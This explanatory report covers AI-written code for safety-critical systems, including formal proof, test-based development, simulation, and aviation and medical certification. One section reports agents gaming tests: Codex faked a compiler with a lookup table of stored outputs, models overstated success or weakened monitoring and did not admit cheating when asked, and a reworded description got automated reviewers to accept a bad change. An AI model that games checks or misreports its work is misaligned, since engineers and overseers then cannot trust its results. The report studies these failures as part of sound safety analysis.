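With machine-checked proof, an AI only has to succeed occasionally, rather than 99.9% of the time, because the checker rejects its failures. In Ord's model, if time horizons double every 3.6 months, AI reaches 99.9% success on a task 34 months after it reaches 50%. But proof makes the task longer. For seL4, the code and proof together took about ten times as much human work as the code alone. AI would reach 50% success on a task ten times as long 12 months after reaching it on the original task. For requirements that people can state exactly, AI could therefore write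 the code reliably almost two years sooner with proof.

The gain shrinks if the AI also makes mistakes in the requirements. The table assumes that proof catches every other serious fault and that nobody corrects the requirements. It counts the wait from the date when AI completes half of such coding tasks.

| Share of serious faults that are in the requirements | Wait for 99.9% reliability |
|---|---|
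| Any share, without proof | 34 months |
| 50%, with proof | 30 months |
| 10%, with proof | 22 months |
| 1% or less, with proof | 12 months |

These figures are rough because they assume that AI improves at proofs and requirements as fast as at benchmark tasks. If Leveson is right that most software accidents come from errors in requirements, the gain would be less than four months. But those accidents happened after engineers had tested the code and removed many of its other faults, so requirements errors may make up a smaller share of an AI's unchecked mistakes.

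Encryption routines, compilers and simple interlocks are close to the 12-month case, because engineers can often say exactly what each must do. Proof would change the date much less for software that decides when a car should brake for a pedestrian or which alarms a drug pump should sound.

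## Why is trial and error with AI trusted in some fields and not in others?

Nobody can specify exactly when a car should brake for a pedestrian, so engineers have to test such software and repair what fails. AI agents work the same way, and one may write, test and repair code hundreds of times in a night. This has made AI very productive on ordinary software, but trial and error is much less reliable for a machine whose failures are expensive to produce or hard to notice.

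### Tasks that AI can check for itself

Greenblatt's spring 2026 post for Redwood Research concerns software tasks that need no new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check. One example is writing a replacement for an existing program, since an agent can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs. He estimated that the best public models in March had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks. He expected that to reach years to decades by the end of 2026, but only hours or days at 90% reliability.

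This drop is much steeper than the one in METR's data. If the 50% horizon is one working year and the 90% horizon is two days, the first is about 125 times as long as the second. The ratio would be 7 in Ord's model and 15 on GPT-5's curve. Greenblatt adds that an agent tends to succeed or fail consistently on a given task, so the 50% figure mostly reflects differences between tasks. An agent could therefore finish some very large projects and still fail a tenth of the jobs that take a person two days.

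Greenblatt attributes the agents' long task horizons to their ability to recover from mistakes. Several agents can write the tests, so that one agent's misunderstanding doesn't ruin the project. An agent that noticed and repaired all its mistakes could work on a task of any length, so he expects each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last.

Easy checking also helps AI companies train their models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. Newsroom America reports that this method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The gains have continued, and METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

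Some tasks are easy for an AI company to score but hard for the agent to check while it works. Greenblatt thinks that AI does far worse on these than on tasks it can check itself, and that it does only somewhat worse still on tasks that are hard for anyone to check. Writing brake software can easily be a task of the first kind, because engineers with a test track can score an agent's finished code, but the agent can't drive the car after every edit.

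Greenblatt tried the method on two projects that he thought would take people three to 30 years of work. After an hour or two of his guidance, the agents produced what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. One program came close to a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. The agents also tended to stop too early, and their code was low quality.

Concurrent software, Greenblatt's exception, may require a developer to understand the whole design before improving any part of it. Timing faults are also hard to repair by trial and error. Suppose two parts of a program clash in one run out of 10,000. A set of 100 test runs will miss the fault 99% of the time. If a run does fail, the agent may change an unrelated line and conclude that it has repaired the fault because the next 100 runs pass. Testing each part separately won't reveal the fault, because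 each part works correctly by itself.

### Five conditions for relying on the cycle

An AI agent can make many attempts only if each trial uses few resources and gives fast feedback. Failures must also be reversible, or the harm from a single bad trial could outweigh the benefit of all the good ones. Even then, a successful trial is weak evidence unless the tests resemble real use and faults are visible when they occur.

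All five conditions have to hold for the same trial. A simulated car crash costs little and can be undone, but the simulation may omit whatever causes real crashes. Testing in real traffic includes those causes, but a crash there can't be undone.

| Field | Cheap trials | Fast feedback | Reversible failures | Tests like real use | Visible faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web services | Yes | Minutes | Usually | Yes | Mostly |
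| Cars | In simulation | Slow for rare events on the road | Code yes, crashes no | Partly | Common ones |
| Aircraft | In simulation | Years for rare events in service | Code yes, crashes no | For known conditions | Common ones |
| Medical devices | On the bench | Slow in patients | Code yes, injuries no | Partly, since patients and users vary | Can look like illness or user error |
| Nuclear protection | In simulation | Real demands are rare | Only if another protection works | For known accidents | Often hidden until a demand |
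| Spacecraft | In simulation | Minutes to hours by radio | Sometimes | Partly | Only through transmitted data |
| Chip design | Before fabrication | Months after fabrication | Rarely after fabrication | Closely for logic, less so for ageing | Mostly, for logic |

A web company can release a change to 1% of its users, watch for errors and restore the old version within minutes. Mistakes in ordinary software aren't always this easy to reverse. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed. Many couldn't start properly and download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

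Car makers can also send out corrections quickly, though Waymo's school-bus problem persisted after one such correction. Aircraft software can be easy to restore. In October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down in flight, injuring passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data, and the next month it called for action on about 6,000 aircraft. On most of them, technicians could reinstall an earlier version of the software in a few hours. But a test would have to corrupt the right data at the right moment to reveal this weakness.

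With medical devices, a software fault may cause harm outside the part being tested. In 2024 a version of the phone app for an insulin pump made by Tandem Diabetes Care kept crashing and restarting. This caused extra Bluetooth traffic, which drained the pump's battery, so pumps shut down sooner than their users expected. The FDA's recall notice recorded more than 200 injuries and no deaths. Tests of the app alone could have revealed the crashes, but not their effect on the pump.

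A nuclear protection system may go years without a real need to act, so engineers get little feedback from its operation. But its job is narrow, and they can simulate thousands of known accidents.

Trial and error with AI suits chip design well, even though failures are expensive. Making a corrected version of an advanced chip takes months and can cost tens of millions of dollars, so the industry has invested heavily in checking designs before fabrication. Engineers simulate the circuit, run it on reprogrammable hardware and use formal proof for parts such as arithmetic units. An AI agent can repeat much of this checking after every change. This fits the break-even calculation, in which expensive failures rule out an unreliable author only where checks are weak.

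The checks still miss many faults. In a 2024 survey by the Wilson Research Group for Siemens, which sells verification tools, only 14% of chip projects succeeded on their first fabrication. Some faults also lie outside the logic. In 2024 Intel found that control code in two generations of its desktop processors could request too high a voltage, which aged a circuit until the computer became unstable. An update prevented further damage but couldn't repair chips that had already aged.

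### Claude's route for a Mars rover

In 2009 the Mars rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never moved again. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* cites this loss to explain why route planning takes so much care. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so operators cannot steer a rover as it moves. They send a list of waypoints and learn later how the drive went.

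On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover followed routes planned by Anthropic's Claude. It drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover. Claude used orbital images and slope data to build a path from ten-metre segments, critiqued and revised its plan, and wrote the commands in the rover's own language.

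JPL's engineers then ran the commands through the simulation they use for every day's driving and checked more than 500,000 variables. They also compared the route with photographs taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen. The photographs showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers adjusted the route there. During the drives, the rover's own navigation software could steer around obstacles between waypoints.

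The ground photographs were an especially useful check because they contained information that the orbital images lacked. If Claude had reviewed its plan again using only the orbital images, it might have missed the same detail. The engineers changed the route before sending it, so the description in JPL's announcement of a route made without input from human planners is true only of the draft.

Two successful drives are also very little evidence of reliability. A planner that succeeded only 22% of the time would have a 5% chance of succeeding twice in a row. Claude planned these short drives but did not write the rover's flight software. People remain in charge of the result, and the engineers estimate that using AI this way will halve planning time.

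### Passing the tests without doing the job

An agent that keeps working until its tests pass may write code that does little except pass them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the task's author didn't intend.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 30 programming projects, from a 1,500-line file reader to a 110,000-line operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature separately, but not tests that combined those features. Nearly every agent did very well on the visible tests, but many did far worse on the hidden ones. At the 90th percentile, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size.

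In one project, which was to write a compiler, OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the correct outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only looked up answers in that table, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the withheld ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the withheld ones. The system that chose between versions dropped the real compiler because it scored lower on the visible tests.

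Such deliberate cheating was rare in the experiment. More often, features worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the withheld ones. The same weakness could be deadly in a drug pump, whose software might pass separate tests for changing the dose and sounding an alarm, but fail to sound the alarm while the dose is changing.

Even a good program can have this kind of gap. Greenblatt's evidence included a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written almost entirely by itself, although Zhao and colleagues say that people supervised it throughout. The compiler has 186,000 lines and passes a well-known set of more than 900 test programs. It scored 83% on the withheld tests in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, losing points mostly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The programs in the well-known set were all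 valid.

Measured rates of cheating depend heavily on how tempting a test's shortcuts are. Thaman (2026) found rates between 0% and 13.9% for 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), where researchers planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reviewers judged 57% of solutions to be reward hacking, with rates ranging from 21% for Kimi K2.5 to 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that Transluce, an AI research group, found severe cases of overstated success or weakened monitoring in nearly 2% of real coding sessions.

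Cheating can also distort the time horizons behind many forecasts. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested the same way. The model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, but more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

You can't reliably find out whether a model cheated by asking it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat on some of the institute's hacking tests. When asked afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Telling a model not to cheat helps only partly. *Alignment Assessment (Part 1)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of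 impossible coding problems, and on 20% when told not to.

Better training may reduce deliberate cheating quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model never went beyond its authorised target on a set of difficult or impossible hacking tasks, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. This is the company's own test of one kind of misbehaviour. We can learn little from it about features that fail when combined, which can happen even when the agent is trying to do the job properly. Stronger models had smaller gaps in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but none closed the gap completely.

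### Why engineers should withhold some tests

A test provides evidence when bad code is likely to fail it. If half of an agent's programs are sound and always pass, and the unsound ones pass 10% of the time, then 91% of the programs that pass are sound. But if the agent can see the tests and repairs its programs until 95% of the unsound ones pass, only 51% of the passing programs are sound, so a pass gives engineers almost no information. The tests are still useful to the agent, because some of its repairs are probably real improvements.

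Withheld tests are useful only while the agent learns nothing from them. If it submits 20 different unsound versions, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, there is an 88% chance that at least one passes. Engineers who send a failed version back for repair therefore need new tests for the next one.

Making all the tests visible is not a reliable substitute. When Zhao and colleagues showed agents tests that combined features, the gap on a database project fell from 35 percentage points to nine, but on the compiler project it grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to meet so many requirements at once.

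*Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a low score on withheld tests doesn't prove that the agent cheated. It may have made a mistake. An engineer deciding whether to release a brake controller should reject the code in either case, but the cause of the low score affects what to do next. A misunderstanding may call for a clearer requirement, whereas cheating is a reason to distrust the agent's other work.

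### Can simulation bring every field into the cycle?

With a good enough simulator, agents could try out code for any machine almost as easily as for a website. Engineers could also test the rare events they know about, since a simulator can produce an engine failure every minute. Simulating Ariane 5's real flight path before launch would have exposed the overflow error that destroyed the rocket.

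Simulation helps less with events that its builders left out. Suppose a simulator reproduces 99% of the dangerous failures that would occur in service, and an agent repairs every one of them without adding new faults. The failure rate falls a hundredfold, and further runs can't reduce it. Going from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ failures per hour requires a ten-thousandfold reduction, so the simulator would have to reproduce 99.99% of the dangerous failures. Engineers can't directly measure that share for aircraft, because real failures are too rare.

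Agents can also learn to exploit a simulator's errors. Rogero recalls a virtual body that was supposed to learn to walk but used a fault in the simulated physics to slide along the ground. Earlier work by Zhao and colleagues suggests that more trials can make this worse. They had agents speed up small programs for graphics chips, then tested the results in full AI training runs. In 74% of cases, the small program ran faster by itself but the full run did not. The gap between success rates on the small test and in the full run grew from 26 percentage points after ten rounds of changes to 58 after 100. Longer searches may therefore require more accurate simulators.

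Better simulation will probably let agents find and repair the common faults in all seven fields. For reactor protection, where the physics of many accidents is well known and the reliability requirement is fairly modest, it could also supply much of the evidence that the software is safe. It is unlikely to do so for flight controls, where the required failure rate is 10⁻⁹.

Fields with large fleets can use what their vehicles encounter to improve their simulators. When a robotaxi meets a situation that its simulator lacked, engineers can add that situation and test every later version of the software against it, although the first car had to meet it on a real road. A one-off space probe has no fleet to learn from, so its engineers may discover what their simulator left out only when the probe fails.

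## What must happen before regulators accept AI-written code?

None of the main safety standards requires a human author, so a company can already seek approval for AI-written code, provided it supplies the same evidence as for any other code. Wei and colleagues point out that code accepted with minimal review, as in vibe coding, cannot be certified under the aircraft, car or industrial standards. Gathering the required evidence is much of the work, so AI will save little labour until regulators accept automated checks as evidence.

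### One function from requirement to approval

Suppose an airliner's software limits how far the rudder can move at high speed, and a failure could tear off the tail. The avionics standard DO-178C would class this software as Level A, its most demanding grade.

Engineers first write requirements for the aircraft system. DO-178C doesn't cover validating these requirements (Pothon, 2013, *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*), so other engineers must establish that requirements such as the rudder limits are right. The company also gives the regulator a plan naming any tools it wants to rely on.

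Programmers then break the requirements down until they are detailed enough to code from, and trace each one to the lines that fulfil it. They also trace each line back to a requirement, so if the code relaxes the rudder limit when a sensor fails, but no requirement mentions this, somebody has to find out why. AI can do much of this work. Wei and colleagues' pipeline records links from each requirement through the code to the proofs, and *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) describes language models that draft requirements.

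At Level A, 30 of the 71 objectives call for independence, meaning someone other than the developer must do the checking. An engineer who prompts an AI to write the code is in effect its developer, so a colleague should verify it. Using a second AI as the only reviewer would be risky even if a regulator allowed it. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite a study by Mitropoulos and others in which the description of a change swayed automated reviewers. An attacker who could keep rewording the description got a bad change accepted in every case tested.

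Engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests exercise. Level A demands a strict form in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the limiter engages when the aircraft is in flight and either of two airspeed sensors reads high. There are eight combinations of these three conditions, but four tests are enough:

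| In flight? | Sensor 1 high? | Sensor 2 high? | Limiter engages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The top two rows differ only in whether the aircraft is in flight, so they show that this condition matters. Other pairs of rows do the same for each sensor. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

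If the tests don't run some of the code, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) reports that developers of drone software needed repeated rounds of testing to close such gaps. An AI could close them quickly by reading the code and writing tests to reach every branch. But those tests would confirm whatever the code already did, and engineers could no longer use the coverage figure to find missing requirements.

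Finally, the company summarises the evidence for the regulator and must produce the rest on request. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that AI "is not accountable for anything" and holds designers responsible for AI that runs in aircraft. There is even less reason to hold an AI accountable if it only helped write the software.

| Step | What AI can speed up | What a person must answer for |
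|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Drafting them and finding contradictions | Whether they are right for the aircraft |
| Tracing | Proposing and checking links | Whether the code really fulfils each requirement |
| Coding | Nearly all of it | Accepting the result |
| Review | Finding faults | An independent judgement |
| Tests and coverage | Writing tests and finding gaps | Whether expected results come from the requirements |
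| Later changes | Listing what a change affects | Deciding what to verify again |
| Approval | Assembling the evidence | Signing the submission |

### Why is an AI model hard to qualify?

A company can skip some of this checking if it qualifies a tool, which means showing that the tool's output can be trusted without a full check. DO-330, the companion standard on tools, has five qualification levels. A tool that could put a fault into Level A software needs level 1, the most demanding. A tool that could only fail to detect a fault usually needs level 5. If the company also uses that tool's results to justify dropping other checks, the requirement rises to level 4 for software at Levels A and B.

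Of the tools that can introduce faults, Pothon thinks companies may seek qualification only for automatic code generators, which turn an engineer's diagram or model into code. To qualify a generator, its developers write down every rule it uses to translate the model, review the rules and test that the generator follows them. This takes about as much effort as developing the flight software itself. The company can then skip most of the review of the generated code, but must still check the code's running time and memory use.

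An AI model has no such list of rules. Its varying output is a lesser problem, because a company could freeze one copy of the model and fix its settings and hardware so that the same prompt always produced the same code. Even then, a small change in the prompt's wording might produce a different program. Testers of a conventional generator can group similar inputs and test examples from each group, but nobody knows which prompts to an AI are similar enough for a test of one to be evidence about another.

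Freezing a model also means giving up later improvements. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a conventional program checker, warns that any release that changes the checker's capabilities may need requalification. AI companies replace their leading models every few months. Each qualification also covers a tool's use on only one system, although a company can reuse much of the evidence for other systems.

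Conventional code generators make mistakes too. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) lists faults reported in Copilot, a generator of monitoring software unrelated to Microsoft's assistant. In one case, the generated C code accessed memory outside its buffer. Developers can usually trace such a fault to a translation rule and correct it, but nobody can yet reliably trace and correct a large language model's faults in this way.

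### Treating the AI as an untrusted author

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says in a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that AI tools may not need qualification if people or other tools fully and independently verify their output. It adds that a company that relies on the output without such checks should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

Companies can start using AI code assistants now. Boeing's *Shaping AI for the Sky* (2025) describes a software engineer who uses one and says that work which once took days now takes moments. The article doesn't show how much of that code runs on aircraft or how long it takes to check.

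Those checks offset much of the labour saved. Suppose writing the code takes 15% of a project's labour, checking it takes 50%, and requirements and other work take the rest. If AI wrote the code with no human labour, the company would save 15% of the total. If trusted tools also took over four-fifths of the checking, it would save 55%. These shares are illustrative, but they show why qualifying the checking tools is worth more than qualifying the AI that writes the code.

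Qualifying a checker is also much easier. At level 5, a company can do it without information from the supplier about how the checker was built. DO-330 discusses how a qualified checker can verify an unqualified tool's output. The checker has to cover every objective the company claims, and a single error must not be able to affect both tools. Using separate development teams or different technical methods helps prevent such shared errors. A proof checker paired with an AI model meets the second condition well, but two language models might not.

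A company can later justify relying more on a checking tool if the tool has a good record. Pothon describes a company that qualifies a tool at level 5, continues its other checks, and records what they find. If some of those checks never find an error that the tool missed, the company can propose dropping them and raising the tool to level 4. Regulators could gradually gain confidence in AI-assisted development in the same way, although the company saves little while it gathers the evidence.

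### What credit does a proof earn?

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, lets machine-checked proofs replace some reviews and tests. The FAA has recognised it for years, including in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), but only for use alongside DO-178C. A company has to show that its proof method is sound and justify the assumptions behind each proof.

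If proofs replace tests, measuring which code the tests exercised no longer makes sense. The company instead has to show that its requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond them. It must also show that the compiled program keeps any property proved about the source code, and it still has to run tests on the real hardware.

For the rudder limiter, a proof that the command stays within the limit at every speed could replace many tests. Airbus used proofs in place of some unit tests on the A380, before DO-333 existed. Regulators can therefore use an existing kind of evidence for AI-written code. They still have to decide how much of the credit they already give proofs should apply when an AI also wrote the specification, and the safest approach is to have a person validate the specification.

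### Cars, factories, medical devices and reactors

Other fields also let engineers compensate for an untrusted tool, but they grade tools differently:

| Field | Standard | How it would treat an AI that writes code |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | ISO 26262 | Needs no qualification if other checks are very likely to catch its errors |
| Industrial control | IEC 61508 | Probably class T3, with compilers, which calls for evidence about the tool or measures to control its faults |
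| Medical devices | IEC 62304 | No separate qualification levels for tools; engineers verify the code according to the harm it could cause |
| US nuclear plants | IEEE 7-4.3.2 | Acceptable without validating the tool if later verification would catch the defects it lets through |

Medical-device makers must also validate the software they use in their quality systems, and riskier uses require more evidence. An AI that only suggests code for engineers to check would need less evidence than one that approves test results.

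The amount regulators review before release varies more than the standards do. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government investigates and orders recalls afterwards. American law does not require ISO 26262, so a carmaker could adopt AI-written code without seeking approval first. European authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale, and United Nations rules require makers to assess whether a software update affects that approval. Aircraft and reactor regulators examine much more of the development process in advance.

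### Rules for AI inside products

Most of what regulators have published about AI concerns machine learning that runs in a product, such as a neural network that spots other aircraft. These rules wouldn't apply to an ordinary rudder-limiting program written by an AI.

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI for aviation in November 2025. It covers machine learning from data and leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that by September 2026 the agency still had to respond to comments on the proposal, and that it planned a second one to adapt the framework to each part of aviation.

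AI as a development tool has received less attention. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that the draft standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The appendix could eventually give companies an agreed method for doing this. Unmanned Airspace reported that in 2024 the FAA planned a policy statement asking applicants to disclose AI used in their systems or in preparing documents. In its 2026 article *BWB and AI*, the consultancy JDA Solutions finds no FAA rule specifically for AI-generated aircraft designs and expects the agency to hold them to its existing requirements.

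The FAA may also use AI for its own work. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, named certification projects as a possible use (Daleo, 2026, *Bedford*). This could shorten the wait for approval, but it wouldn't reduce the evidence a company has to supply.

Nuclear regulators from the United States, Britain and Canada published joint principles for AI in 2024. The principles mainly concern AI systems used at nuclear sites, and the regulators call for more care where an AI has more autonomy or its failure would do more harm. The principles don't create an approval route for AI-written reactor protection software, which still has to meet the ordinary nuclear software standards.

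The FDA has gone furthest in approving changes ahead of time. Since December 2022, American law has let it approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. It then needs no new application to release changes that stay within the plan. The FDA's 2024 guidance on these plans is for devices that contain AI, such as a scanner whose maker wants to retrain its image-recognition model.

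The law isn't limited to AI devices. A pump maker could perhaps use a plan for AI-written updates that support new sensors, with fixed tests for each one. A plan can't cover a fault nobody foresaw, but the FDA already lets makers release many repairs without a new application if the repairs only restore a device to its approved specification. For such repairs, the maker's own verification may take longer than the regulator's review.

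### Who is liable for a fault?

A company that sells a product containing AI-written code generally can't escape liability by blaming the AI. The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that a programmer was careless. Courts can ease this burden of proof when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to meet.

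It is less clear whether the AI's supplier would share the cost. The directive also covers makers of defective components, but only a coding model's output, not the model itself, is a component of the brake controller it helped to write. American law varies by state, and contracts can limit what a supplier owes its business customers. Until courts settle the question, a manufacturer should expect to bear most of the loss, which gives it good reason to check everything the AI writes.

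### How long could acceptance take?

Earlier changes give a rough idea of the delay:

| Change | Start | Later milestone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA recognition of DO-178C | Standard issued, December 2011 | FAA circular, July 2013 | 19 months |
| ISO 26262 | First edition, 2011 | Second edition, 2018 | 7 years |
| TargetLink, a code generator for cars | On sale, 1999 | Safety certificate from the testing body TÜV SÜD, 2009 | 10 years |
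| ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system | Research under way, 2008 | Industry standard, 2018 | 10 years |
| SCADE, a code generator for aircraft | Research on its language, mid-1980s | Qualified for Level A, around 2000 | About 15 years |

ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, is an encouraging precedent. The FAA's roadmap explains that the system's designers replaced hand-built scenarios with risk models developed through machine learning. Computers worked out much of the logic, but it stays fixed in flight, so engineers could test it extensively before release.

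Guidance on new methods also arrives slowly. DO-178B set out criteria for qualifying tools in 1992, and the FAA was still explaining how to apply them in 1999, in its *Guidelines for the Qualification of Software Tools Using RTCA/DO-178B*. ED-324, the planned aviation standard for products that contain AI, had a target date of December 2025, according to EUROCAE, the European body helping to write it. By June 2026, ELISA listed it as due at the end of 2026.

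Established companies have another reason to wait. The FAA's 2017 circular lets them keep using processes approved under DO-178B for new software, as long as they don't change those processes significantly. Having an AI write the code could easily count as a significant change, and the company would then have to move to DO-178C.

These precedents suggest that the wait for approval depends on how the AI is used. Companies can use AI to draft code now, if they check all of it. Replacing most human code review with proofs and qualified checking tools needs no new aviation standard, so the first approvals could plausibly come within three to seven years. Qualifying the AI itself as a trusted source of Level A code would probably take more than a decade, and might be unnecessary if the checking tools are good enough.

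In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow adoption of AI in general. They argue that its use in safety-critical work lags far behind its invention because organisations need time to test it and change how they work. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them. They also discuss a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate to its developer but missed two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it in a hospital.

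The sepsis tool made predictions about patients as it ran, whereas an AI-written program can stay unchanged while people check it for months, so the argument applies less strongly to AI as a programmer. It still applies to the engineers, auditors and suppliers who would have to change their methods, and the history of code generators supports it.

Competition could lead regulators to accept AI-written code sooner if one manufacturer used AI to develop products much faster than its rivals, but it could also weaken safety checks. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from a competing Airbus plane, and regulators left much of the safety assessment to Boeing.

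Defence demand could have a larger effect, because armed forces approve their own aircraft and can accept more risk. DARPA, the American defence research agency, reported that a team testing AI pilots on a modified F-16 changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots were on board to take control if needed. This shows how fast developers can change software on an experimental aircraft, but 21 flights provide very little of the evidence an airliner needs.

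Proof that AI makes software safer would be the best reason for regulators to move faster, but *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) emphasises that certified flight software already has an excellent safety record. A company could build a case by running AI checkers on software already in service and reporting the dangerous faults they find. If the checkers regularly found faults that certified processes had missed, regulators might require AI checking well before they trusted AI to write the code.
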